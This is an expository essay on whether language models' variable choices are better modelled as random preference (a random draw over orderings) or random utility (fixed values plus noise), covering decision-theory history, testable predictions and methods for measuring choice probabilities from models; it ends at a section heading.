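# Random preference and random utility as accounts of variable choice in language models

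## Two accounts of why a language model's choices vary

At each step of writing, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a random draw based on those probabilities determines which token comes next. The model can therefore give different answers to the same question, even when the wording is identical. When a question offers options, an option's *choice probability* is the share of repeats on which the model chooses it. Researchers have begun to treat these probabilities as evidence of what a model prefers, which requires an account of why its choices vary.

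Suppose we ask a model 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, to choose between two options. Option A pays $40 for certain. Option B pays $100 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The model picks A 70 times and B 30 times.

One account gives the model a fixed valuation of each option, with A valued above B. Noise disturbs every comparison, and on 30 of the 100 occasions it was large enough to put B ahead. The other account gives the model several complete rankings of the options, some with A above B and some with B above A. Each time the question comes up, a random draw selects one ranking, and the model applies it without error. On 70 of the 100 occasions, the selected ranking had A above B.

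Both accounts fit the 100 answers equally well. If the model has fixed values, the 70% reflects how much more it values A than B, and the 30 choices of B are mistakes. If the model draws a ranking each time it answers, the 70% reflects only how often it draws one that favours A, and the 30 choices of B follow from less common rankings that may be perfectly coherent.

### Utilities, orderings and lotteries

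An *ordering* is a ranking of every option that contains no cycles. For example, someone who ranks tea above coffee, coffee above water, and tea above water has an ordering of the three drinks. If they ranked water above tea instead, the ranking would form a cycle and would not be an ordering.

A *utility* is a number attached to an option, with higher numbers for better options. Tea 3, coffee 2, water 1 expresses the ordering above, and so does tea 300, coffee 2, water 1. The sizes of the gaps mean nothing as long as the numbers only have to reproduce a ranking. They become meaningful if random noise often reverses the order of two options when the gap between them is small, and rarely when it is large. The frequency of reversals then indicates the size of the gap, so under the fixed-value account, we can infer the strength of a preference from a choice probability.

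A *lottery* is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. B is a lottery, and A is the limiting case with one certain payoff. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one chooser's utility is the square root of the dollar amount. This chooser values A at √40, about 6.3, and B at half of √100, which is 5, and so takes the certain $40. A second chooser, whose utility is the number of dollars, values A at 40 and B at 50, and so takes the gamble. Both choosers maximize expected utility, but the first is more cautious.

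On the fixed-value account, the square-root utilities could hold on all 100 occasions, with noise reversing the gap of 1.3 on 30 of them. On the other account, the ordering itself could vary, with the square-root ordering applying on 70 occasions and the dollar-counting ordering on 30.

The two accounts make different predictions when the certain payment changes. If the noise follows the usual S-shaped logistic curve, scaled to give 70% at $40, the fixed-value account predicts that the model takes the certain money 58% of the time at $30 and 78% of the time at $49. The two-ordering account predicts 70% at all three amounts, because the cautious ordering ranks any certain sum above $25 over the gamble and the dollar-counting one ranks the gamble over any certain sum below $50. The contrast is this sharp only because the example has just two orderings. With a whole range of attitudes to risk,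 the share would also rise smoothly, and on some sets of questions the two accounts make identical predictions. Even then, the rise would reflect how many orderings switch sides between one amount and the next, not how far apart the options are in value under any of them.

### Strength of preference, and the status of the minority

Most work on language models' preferences takes choice probabilities to measure strength of preference. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mean utility and a variance to every outcome from a model's pairwise choices, and took the mean as the outcome's utility to the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) starts from utilities of the same kind, fitted so that a larger gap between two outcomes means a higher probability of choosing the one with higher utility. The experimenters took outcomes from the top and bottom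 thirds of a model's fitted ranking, told the model that a sponsor would fund one of them if the model's work won a competition, and had judges compare the work done under each promise.

Choosing prizes by their fitted utilities makes sense if the model has a single valuation. If its choices come from several orderings, a minority of them may put an outcome from the top third near the bottom, and the same prize would attract the model on some runs and repel it on others. All 28 fits in that study predicted more than 85% of choices on held-out pairs. This is reassuring about the direction of the model's preferences, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of orderings, because a single scale would also predict most choices if one ordering were dominant.

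The right way to handle the 30% also depends on the account. If those choices are slips, a developer can ask the question 15 times and take the majority answer without losing anything of value. At a choice probability of 70%, the majority answer is A about 95% of the time. If the choices come from a coherent ordering, the same procedure suppresses an outlook that some users would have shared. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that a user gets one sampled answer, so a model can look stable on average while individual conversations differ in a meaningful way.

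They also give a reason to expect a language model to have several orderings. Its training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and the later rounds of training combine feedback from many annotators who may apply different standards to the same comparison. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". Economists distinguish random choice that arises because different people choose differently from random choice that arises because one person chooses differently at different times. A language model is one chooser trained on many people's writing, so their disagreements could plausibly survive as variation within the model.

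Coherent choices can still be wrong, though. On questions with a right answer, such as which of two cities is larger, Chawla and colleagues interpret the multiple orderings they recovered as persistent confusion about particular items. They claim only that the choices behave *as if* orderings produced them, which implies nothing about the mechanism inside the network.

A language model does something very close to adding noise to scores, which might seem to favour fixed values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) works this out for choices made in a single token. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token. Sampling then gives exactly the probabilities that would result from adding an independent random amount to every logit and taking the highest total. The random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided,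 and a setting called temperature scales them. In the 70/30 case at temperature 1, the logit of A exceeds that of B by ln(70/30), or 0.85. At temperature 0.5, the same gap would give A 84% of the time.

This result, however, is weaker evidence for a fixed valuation than it looks. A logit is computed for a token in a particular prompt, so A's logit can change when C replaces B as the alternative. Any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as a logit gap, whatever process produced it. The claim that an option keeps the same score from question to question needs separate evidence. Buchanan and Foster listed the conditions that a stable preference would have to meet and tested them. They found that the models' ranking of options held up fairly well, but the strength of preference did not.

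Their result also concerns answers of one token. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning is sampled at random. An early sentence about the danger of ending up with nothing could make everything after it more likely to favour A. That would be more like drawing a preference ordering at random than adding random noise to a final score, but this is a conjecture until someone checks it against choices.

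### Where the accounts come from

The fixed-value account is the older one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set it out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927. He supposed that a stimulus produces a somewhat different impression on each occasion, scattered around a most common value, and he measured the distance between two stimuli by the distance between those common values. In his notation,

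S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ measure the scatter of each impression, r is the correlation between the two, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion of judgements. For a proportion of 70%, x₁₂ is 0.52. With equal scatter and no correlation, A then sits 0.74 standard deviations above B. If the scatter is twice as wide, so is the distance, which means that one choice probability fixes the gap only relative to the noise.

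In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, proposed a rule with no explicit noise. Each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the total for the menu. Values of 7 and 3 give the 70/30 split. The logarithms of those values differ by 0.85, which is also the logit gap at temperature 1, because Luce's rule and a language model's sampling rule are the same formula.

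Economists were slower to drop the assumption that people choose with perfect consistency. Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilizing the consumer*, traces the idea of a probabilistic consumer through 1950s work by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, Jacob Marschak and Richard Quandt, and notes that such models became standard practice only from the 1980s, mainly through Daniel McFadden's multinomial logit. Marschak also worked on the second account. In 1960 he and H. D. Block studied which choice probabilities can arise from a probability distribution over orderings, and in 1963 he, Gordon Becker and Morris DeGroot applied random orderings to choices between lotteries.

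*Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) traces the random-preference approach to that 1963 work and describes it through "states of mind". A person may feel bold at one moment and cautious at the next, and each state has its own utility function. Someone who obeys expected utility obeys it in every state, but their utility function is more cautious in some states than in others.

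The idea of random preference entered experimental economics in earnest with Loomes and Sugden (1995), *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*. Experimenters had known for decades that people who face the same pair of lotteries twice within a short period often switch, commonly in 15% to 30% of cases. Two models of error had recently appeared, one by David Harless and Colin Camerer that allowed a constant chance of a mistake on every choice, and one by John Hey and Chris Orme that added noise to a fixed value. Loomes and Sugden developed the random draw of a preference as a third approach, and showed that the same theory of choice can make very different predictions depending on the model of randomness paired with it.

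*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) compares random preference, random utility and constant-error models on data from 92 people, each of whom answered every question twice. Excluding pairs in which one lottery was plainly better, the second answer differed from the first in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%. For comparison, someone who chose one option with a fixed probability of 70% each time would give different answers 42% of the time. The constant-error model generally did poorly, and neither of the other two explained all the data.

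### Two meanings of "random utility"

The phrase "random utility" has different meanings in economics and machine learning. Its meaning in economics is very broad. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) define it as a fixed utility plus a random term for each option, where the option with the higher total is chosen. They place no restriction on how the random terms relate to one another, and they note that this additive form loses no generality when the number of options is finite.

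The form therefore covers both accounts of the 70/30 model. If the fixed part is zero and the random terms for A and B are 6.3 and 5 with probability 0.7, and 40 and 50 with probability 0.3, the model draws one of two orderings. If instead the random terms are independent of each other and the fixed part favours A, the model has a fixed valuation with noise. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) applies the economists' decomposition into a systematic part and an error term to language models, but that decomposition alone does not determine which account is meant.

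In much machine-learning work, "random utility" means only fixed scores plus independent noise. Chawla and colleagues define random utility models that way and compare them with a mixture of orderings. An economist would call the mixture a random utility model too, so the same finding can count against random utility as Chawla and colleagues define it but fit the economist's definition. *Utility Engineering* fits a model with one unchanging mean per outcome and noise around it. However, it introduces random utility models as giving each outcome a stochastic utility instead of a single fixed value, which sounds like a changing preference.

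From here on, a *fixed-valuation model* is a model that gives each option an unchanging utility and adds new noise at each choice. This is what "random utility" means in the title. An *independent-noise model* is a fixed-valuation model whose noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, so the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their utilities. The model in *Utility Engineering* is a fixed-valuation model but not an independent-noise model, because it allows each outcome its own variance.

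In a *random-preference model*, each decision is made by drawing one ordering from a probability distribution over orderings and applying it without error. Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes Loomes and Sugden's theory this way, with a set of orderings for each person and a distribution over the set. The orderings in the set are the *admissible orderings*, and a modeller may restrict them. The best-known restriction in economics admits only orderings that obey expected utility. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random Expected Utility* (2006) gives it an axiomatic foundation.

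| Term in the literature | Where it appears | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Fechner model | Loomes and colleagues | fixed-valuation model |
| Fechnerian random utility | Echenique and Tserenjigmid | independent-noise model |
| Random utility model | Chawla and colleagues; Buchanan and Foster | independent-noise model |
| Random utility model | *Utility Engineering* | fixed-valuation model |
| Random utility | Echenique and Tserenjigmid | random utility (economists' sense), which covers both accounts |
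| Random preference | Loomes and colleagues; Braga | random-preference model |
| Random expected utility | Gul and Pesendorfer | random-preference model that admits only expected-utility orderings |

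## Stating the two accounts so that data can separate them

Write P(x over y) for the choice probability of x when a question offers only x and y. In an independent-noise model, x wins whenever its utility v(x) plus its noise e(x) exceeds v(y) + e(y), or in other words whenever e(y) − e(x) is smaller than v(x) − v(y). The choice probability is therefore

P(x over y) = F(v(x) − v(y)).

Here F(t) is the probability that the difference between two draws of noise is less than t. It rises with t and equals one half at zero, because either of two draws from the same distribution is equally likely to be the larger. F is the logistic curve if the noise is Gumbel and the cumulative normal curve if the noise is normal.

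A random-preference model has no v and no F, only weights on its admissible orderings, and the weights add up to 1:

P(x over y) = total weight of the admissible orderings that put x above y.

Valkanova (2024), in *Revealed preference domains from random choice*, states that for menus of any size, the probability of choosing x is the total weight of the orderings that rank x first among the options on offer. The weights are the same for every menu, which McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues call a consistency principle in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*. If the weights could change from menu to menu, the model would fit any data.

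### Noise on the options draws an ordering

The first formula is a special case of the second. To see why, suppose that every option in the collection, including those the question will leave out, gets its noise before the question is asked.

1. Every option now has a total, its utility plus its noise.
2. Totals are numbers, so they rank all the options without cycles. If the noise varies continuously, ties have probability zero. The totals therefore define an ordering.
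3. The question offers x and y, and the model picks the one with the higher total, which is the one that the ordering puts higher.
4. The noise on the other options had no effect on the choice, so drawing it changed no choice probability.
5. The next question brings new noise and with it a new ordering.

The weight of an ordering is the probability that the noise produces it. For example, A (the certain $40) and B (the gamble on $100) have Luce values of 7 and 3. A third option C, which pays $11 for certain, has a Luce value of about 1 with square-root utilities and the same noise. Under Gumbel noise, A comes first with probability 7/11, and B then beats C with probability 3/4, so the ordering A, B, C has a weight of 47.7%. The weights of the other five orderings are calculated the same way.

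| Ordering, best first | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 47.7% |
| A, C, B | 15.9% |
| B, A, C | 23.9% |
| B, C, A | 3.4% |
| C, A, B | 6.4% |
| C, B, A | 2.7% |

A ranks above B in the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, whose weights add up to 70%. Adding the weights in the same way gives 75% for B over C and 87.5% for A over C, the same as Luce's rule.

The argument requires only that the noise is attached to each option and behaves the same way whatever else is on the menu. The noise doesn't have to be independent or identically distributed across options, so Thurstone's model, which allows unequal variances and correlated impressions, is also a distribution over orderings. A random-preference model that admits every ordering can therefore match any choice probabilities that noise on the options can produce, and no data can show that option noise fits and random preference doesn't.

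A random preference model can produce choices that an independent-noise model cannot. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, uses an example that goes back to Condorcet's voting paradox. It gives equal weight to three orderings, which are x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. In this mixture, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two thirds of the time. An independent-noise model would need v(x) above v(y), v(y) above v(z) and v(z) above v(x), which no three numbers can satisfy.

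### Where pairwise data are silent

Most data sets contain no pattern that clearly separates the two accounts. Suppose one model has a single ordering of ten options and picks the worse option by mistake in 10% of its choices, whatever the pair. Suppose another model never makes mistakes, but draws that same ordering 90% of the time and its exact reverse 10% of the time. Both models pick the option ranked higher in the original ordering 90% of the time on all 45 pairs, so even a million repeats of each question would not separate them.

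Slips can also be described in terms of orderings. A *lapse*, which economists call a tremble, is a choice made at random, and lapses occur at the same rate whatever the options. With two options, half of all lapses land on the better one by chance, so a 10% slip rate means a 20% lapse rate. A model that drew one of all possible orderings with equal probability would also choose at random, so the slipping model is equivalent to a mixture with 80% of the weight on one ordering and 20% spread evenly over all of them. A menu of three options would distinguish it from the mixture with the reversed ordering. That mixture picks the best option 90% of the time, the worst 10%, and the middle one never, while the slipping model picks the best about 87% of the time and each of the others about 7%.

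Even with larger menus, finding that some mixture of orderings fits doesn't establish which orderings the model has. Valkanova adapts an example with four options, w, x, y and z. One model splits its weight evenly between the orderings x, y, w, z and y, x, z, w. Another splits it evenly between x, y, z, w and y, x, w, z. They have no ordering in common, yet they give identical choice probabilities on every menu, because in both models x and y each rank first half the time, and w and z each rank above the other half the time.

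Some properties of the orderings can be identified even when several mixtures fit the same choices. Suppose the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each ordering has a favourite and ranks the options on either side of it lower the further away they are. Valkanova proves that if one mixture of such *single-peaked* orderings fits the choices, every other mixture that fits them is single-peaked on the same line. Single-peaked orderings never rank the middle of three options last, and a mixture that sometimes did would give the middle option too small a share in some pair.

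Data therefore cannot distinguish random preference from noise unless one or both accounts are restricted so that each rules out something the other allows. There are four choices to make: which orderings to admit, what form the noise takes, whether to add lapses, and how long a drawn ordering lasts.

### Which orderings to admit

A model that allows every ordering still makes some weak predictions. It satisfies the *triangle condition*, which says that P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) is at most 1. If x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, x must beat z at least 80% of the time. The model also satisfies *regularity*, which says that adding an option to a menu never raises the share of an option already there. McCausland and colleagues note that random utility in the economists' sense implies regularity and regularity implies the triangle condition, but neither converse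 holds. Testing the full set of conditions, the Block-Marschak inequalities, requires data from menus of every size.

One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance for some level. The certain $40 dominates the certain $11, yet three of the six orderings that Gumbel noise produced, with a combined weight of 12.5%, rank the $11 higher. A stricter random-preference model excludes such orderings because nobody could sensibly hold them, so it predicts that the $11 is never chosen over the $40.

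Expected utility is the tightest of the usual restrictions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid write it as noise on the utility of each payoff instead of on the lottery, so a chance p of winning x dollars has the random utility p(u(x) + e(x)), with the utility of nothing set at zero. This links choices across different pairs of lotteries. If we cut the chances of winning in both A and B to a quarter of what they were, both utilities in each draw also fall to a quarter, so the same lottery still has the higher utility and the 70% doesn't change.

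An independent-noise model built on expected utility behaves differently, because each lottery has its own noise, which is not kept in proportion to the noise on the others. The model's fixed valuation obeys expected utility, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that the ordering it draws for any particular choice does so with probability zero. When the chances shrink to a quarter, the utility gap does too, but the noise stays the same size, so the 70% falls to 55%.

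These restrictions suit lotteries. Chawla and colleagues asked language models about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, which have no stated probabilities to scale or mix. For questions like these, an investigator can sometimes use dominance (saving five lives is better than saving only two of the same five) or a natural ordering of the options along a line. Otherwise, the only random-preference model available is the weak one that allows everything, and the predictions have to come from the noise account.

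### What noise to allow

The noise must be restricted just as the orderings must, because a fixed valuation with unrestricted noise can also produce a cycle. Suppose x, y and z all have utility 5, and noise makes the total 2, 4 or 9 for x, 1, 6 or 8 for y, and 3, 5 or 7 for z, with equal chances. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each in five cases out of nine.

The strictest limit, identical independent noise, implies *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, the probability that x beats z is at least the larger of those two probabilities. The *moderate* form requires only the smaller, and the *weak* form requires only one half. If the first two probabilities are 60% and 80%, the third must be at least 80% under the strong form, 60% under the moderate form and 50% under the weak form. If the noise is also logistic, the chance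 that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x must equal the chance that all three comparisons go the other way. In the example with A, B and C, both products come to 6.6% (0.7 × 0.75 × 0.125, and 0.875 × 0.25 × 0.3).

With lotteries, identical noise can make the more cautious of two people look less cautious, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid mention as a reason to distrust it. Someone whose utility is the dollar amount to the power 0.1 is far more cautious than the square-root chooser, and values the even chance of $100 at about ten cents. But the higher curvature also compresses the utilities, so the gap between A and B falls from 1.32 to 0.65. With the same noise, the more cautious chooser therefore takes the certain $40 only 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the square-root chooser.

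Scaling the noise to the range of payoffs repairs this. The model divides the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst payoffs in the pair before it applies F:

P(x over y) = F((v(x) − v(y)) / (u(best) − u(worst))).

With the noise again set to give the square-root chooser 70%, the cautious chooser now takes the $40 option 93% of the time. Range scaling also removes the unwanted effect of stake size. Multiplying every payoff by 100 raises the square-root chooser's figure from 70% to 99.98% under identical noise, but leaves it at 70% under range-scaled noise. Range scaling does not help with smaller chances of winning, though. The payoffs in the scaled-down pair are still $0, $40 and $100, so the range is unchanged while the gap in expected utility shrinks, and the prediction is again 55%.

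Option-specific noise, as in Thurstone's model, gives each option its own variance. Suppose x has utility 1 and y and z have utility 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for x and y and 2 for z. With independent normal noise, x beats y 92% of the time, y and z split evenly, and x beats z only 69% of the time. Strong transitivity fails by 23 points even though the utilities are fixed. Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity, but that holds when every option has the same variance. Their rejection of strong transitivity is therefore evidence against identical noise, but the model in *Utility Engineering*, which has separate variances, could still fit their results.

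The size of the noise can also belong to the comparison. He and Natenzon study models of the form

P(x over y) = F((v(x) − v(y)) / d(x, y)),

where d measures how different the options are. They retell a story usually credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, about a child who can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. Adding a bell to the bicycle makes the choice between the two bicycles easy, because they are alike in every other way, but it hardly helps with the pony. If d behaves like a distance, so that going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly, He and Natenzon prove that the model is equivalent to moderate transitivity. Thurstone's normal noise is an instance, with the standard deviation of the difference as d. If d can be any positive number for each pair, the model is equivalent to weak transitivity, which would allow x to beat y 95% of the time, y to beat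 z 95% of the time, and x to beat z only 51% of the time. That breaks the triangle condition, so no mixture of orderings could produce it.

Even with a proper distance, comparison noise can produce choice probabilities that no mixture of orderings can. He and Natenzon give a case with six options, where the chooser always takes 1 over 3 and 6, 2 over 3 and 5, and 4 over 5 and 6. An ordering that puts 3 above 4 must then put 1 above 5 and 2 above 6. No ordering can put both 5 above 1 and 6 above 2, since that would complete a cycle. So at most one of "3 above 4", "5 above 1" and "6 above 2" can hold in any ordering, and under random preference their probabilities add up to at most 1. A moderate-utility model can set them at 52%, 44% and 44%, which add up to 1.4. The two families overlap and neither contains the other, so a very good fit for one on a small set of options is little evidence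 for or against the other.

### Lapses, and how long an ordering lasts

Adding lapses at a rate α changes each choice probability P to α/2 + (1 − α)P, which moves every probability towards one half by the same proportion. Equal probabilities stay equal and unequal ones keep their order, so lapses cannot create a violation of strong transitivity. Nor do they affect the prediction that scaling leaves a 70% choice probability unchanged, since a 10% lapse rate makes it 68% both before and after scaling. Lapses matter most where a model predicts that something never happens. With a 4% lapse rate, any random-preference model that respects dominance predicts that the dominated $11 is chosen 2% of the time. Without lapses, a single choice of the $11 would refute that model.

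Chawla and colleagues include lapses because language models often decline to choose in hard ethical cases and may state that they are picking at random. Their model draws one of several components, each with its own scores and lapse rate, and then applies those scores with logistic noise. It is a hybrid of the two accounts, since each component is an independent-noise model. They acknowledge that the model can't separate several components from correlated noise unless the analyst models the correlations explicitly. The reason is the equivalence above, by which correlated noise on the options is already a mixture of orderings.

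Refusals and label bias need separate treatment. Buchanan and Foster measure the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, and also require that two labels for the same option each be chosen half the time. A model that favours the label "A" would fail that check under either account, so label bias is a defect in the data that cannot help decide between them.

The last choice is how long an ordering persists. McCausland and colleagues assume that the same probabilities govern every choice from a given menu and that choices are independent of one another. This is reasonable for a language model asked each question in a fresh conversation, but an ordering might persist within one conversation. If a model with the 90/10 mixture is asked about all three pairs from x, y and z in a single conversation and draws one ordering for all of them, its three answers all follow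 the usual ordering 90% of the time and all reverse it 10% of the time. If it redraws at each question, the figures are 73% and 0.1%, with mixed answers in the other 27%. Independent slips give the same figures as redrawing, so persistence would separate the two accounts where pairwise frequencies cannot. However, a model that can read its earlier answers may stay consistent with them, whatever produced the first one.

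Some studies choose between the two accounts by assumption. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits one set of utility parameters to each language model's answers on 240 two-option tasks. It rejects a mixed logit, in which the parameters vary between choosers, because it treats a single model's variability as sampling noise. But a mixed logit whose parameters vary from one answer to the next is a version of random preference, so the study excludes that account without testing it. The study also argues that random utility is compatible with a temperature of zero, because the random term then represents unobserved differences between dilemmas. This is a legitimate use of the economists' framework, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same question has no choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for the two accounts to explain.

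The table lists each restriction's predictions. The percentages come from the example with A, B and C, using square-root utilities and logistic noise, and exclude lapses. *Betweenness* means that a probability mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, and every expected-utility ordering satisfies it. "Half-and-half mixture" means a lottery that gives A or B with equal probability.

| Model | Prediction | Section that tests it |
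|---|---|---|
| Random preference, all orderings | Triangle condition holds; cycles such as 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 can occur | Patterns of transitivity |
| Random preference, all orderings | A new option never raises the share of an old one | Menus of three or more options |
| Random preference, orderings that respect dominance | The certain $11 never beats the certain $40 | Stochastic dominance |
| Random preference, expected utility only | A beats B 70% of the time, and still does when the chances of winning shrink to a quarter | Common ratio test |
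| Random preference, expected utility only | A beats the half-and-half mixture 70% of the time, as often as it beats B | Betweenness |
| Identical independent noise, any valuation | Strong transitivity | Patterns of transitivity |
| Identical independent noise around expected utility | The $11 beats the $40 12.5% of the time | Stochastic dominance |
| Identical independent noise around expected utility | 70% falls to 55% when the chances shrink to a quarter | Common ratio test |
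| Identical independent noise around expected utility | A beats the half-and-half mixture 60% of the time | Betweenness |
| Noise scaled to the payoff range | 70% falls to 55% when the chances shrink, but stays at 70% when all payoffs grow a hundredfold | Common ratio test |
| Option-specific normal noise | Moderate transitivity; strong transitivity can fail | Patterns of transitivity |
| Noise on the comparison, any scale for each pair | Weak transitivity only; the triangle condition can fail | Patterns of transitivity |
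| An ordering that lasts a whole conversation | Answers within a conversation agree more often than independent draws would | Collecting the choice data |

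## Collecting the choice data

For the scaled-down lotteries, expected utility with identical noise predicts 55%, while a random-preference model limited to expected-utility orderings predicts 70%. To tell these predictions apart, an experimenter needs choice probabilities accurate to a few percentage points and measured the same way on every menu. The experimenter can read them directly from the model or estimate them by repeating the question and counting the answers.

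### Reading probabilities or counting answers

To read a choice probability, the experimenter gives each option a one-token label such as A or B, asks for the label alone, and records the probability the model assigns to each label as the first token of its answer. This gives the exact probability in one pass through the network, whereas counting answers over repeated calls estimates it with sampling error. If the true probability is 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points after 20 calls and 6.5 after 50. Buchanan and Foster made 20 to 50 calls per menu to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

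Anyone with a model's weights can read the probability of every token, but users of a closed model see only the probabilities the provider returns. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, obtained probabilities for the top five tokens from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, the top eight from Grok 4.1 and the top 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out Claude because Anthropic provides no token probabilities. Published statements about access aren't always reliable, but a single test call shows what a model returns. Buchanan and Foster write that OpenAI's interface exposes no token probabilities, yet Wasson and colleagues read them from GPT-5.2, and *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that tests moral reasoning with fables, used the top 20 from GPT-4o.

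Counting choices recovers the model's own probabilities only if the sampling settings don't change them. Temperature should be 1. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If a model gives A 96% and B 4%, a top-p of 0.95 removes B, so B never appears in the samples. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1, which keeps every token.

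When reading choice probabilities from the first token, a researcher may find that some of the probability falls on tokens that aren't labels. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside the menu, even though Buchanan and Foster had begun its answer with "I choose Option". Dividing each label's probability by the total for both labels hides this problem. If the labels hold 76% of the probability and split it 70/30 in favor of A, the true share for A could be anywhere from 53% to 77%, depending on how the remaining answers would have ended. The problem was minor for Wasson and colleagues, since the two labels held at least 98% of the probability on average in all five of their models.

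The first token can also be a poor guide to the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the one the model chose in its text, and found mismatch rates above 60% in some cases. Much of the mismatch came from models that opened with "Sure" or refused to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored models both ways on a standard knowledge test. Gemma 7B got 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text, while a version of Mistral 7B got 53.2% and 53.6%. These models are old and small, but the gap varied so much between them that it is worth sampling full answers on a few dozen menus before trusting first-token readings on the rest.

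Reasoning changes what the first answer token measures. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning text typically ends in a flat statement such as "Thus choose A", with little said about how probable the alternatives are. Once that sentence is on the page, the label that follows is close to certain. If r stands for a piece of reasoning, the choice probability is

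P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A given r).

Suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning texts conclude in favour of A, and that the label agrees with the conclusion 99% of the time. The probability of choosing A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 69.6%, but the probability measured after any one text is 99% or 1%. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured a related effect in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, uncertainty at the answer token distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance, because the model had already settled on an answer while reasoning. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking did not show this effect, so it varies by model.

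With a reasoning model, then, the experimenter has to sample complete answers, each with its own reasoning. Some models allow the experimenter to switch the reasoning off and read the first token, as Wasson and colleagues did, but a model chooses differently without its reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing, all four made more decisive choices. Estimated risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. The bias towards a position in the list also grew. In Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the first-listed option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). For two equally good options, this means the model chose the first 93% of the time instead of 54%.

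### Why sampling always looks like Gumbel noise

The rule that turns logits into probabilities is called softmax. Write s(i) for the logit of token i divided by the temperature. The softmax rule is

P(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Adding an independent Gumbel draw g(i) to each score and taking the highest total gives the same probabilities. The proof uses the fact that a Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

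1. Token i wins if g(j) is less than g(i) + s(i) − s(j) for every other token j.
2. Let t = exp(−g(i)). For a given t, the probability that token j falls short is exp(−t × exp(s(j) − s(i))).
3. The draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply. All the other tokens fall short with probability exp(−tK), where K is the sum of exp(s(j) − s(i)) over the other tokens.
4. The Gumbel formula implies that t exceeds any positive number y with probability exp(−y), so t has density exp(−t). Averaging exp(−tK) over that density gives ∫ exp(−t) exp(−tK) dt = 1/(1 + K).
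5. Token i would add exp(0) = 1 to the sum in K, so 1 + K is the sum of exp(s(j) − s(i)) over all tokens. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/(1 + K) by exp(s(i)) gives the softmax rule.

In the example with the certain $40 and the gamble, K is exp(−0.85), or 3/7, and 1/(1 + 3/7) is 70%.

The derivation works for any scores, whatever their source. Conversely, softmax can produce any set of positive probabilities on one menu if each option's score is the logarithm of its probability.

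Gumbel noise can fit the choice probabilities on any single menu, even when they come from a mixture of orderings. In the Condorcet mixture, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x two thirds of the time each. The logit gap is ln 2, or 0.69, on every pair, and Gumbel noise fits each pair perfectly, but no fixed scores fit all three. The noise account therefore constrains the data only if the scores must be the same on every menu.

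Buchanan and Foster tested a version of that claim by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and on risk. If choices follow fixed scores, this addition should not change the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, the averages ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. On a single menu, a value of 0.12 means a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, enough to move a 70% share to 13% or 97%. This result counts against fixed scores, but it doesn't support random preference either, because if every ordering puts the inferior portfolio last, adding it leaves the other two portfolios' shares unchanged.

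### Where a language model could draw an ordering

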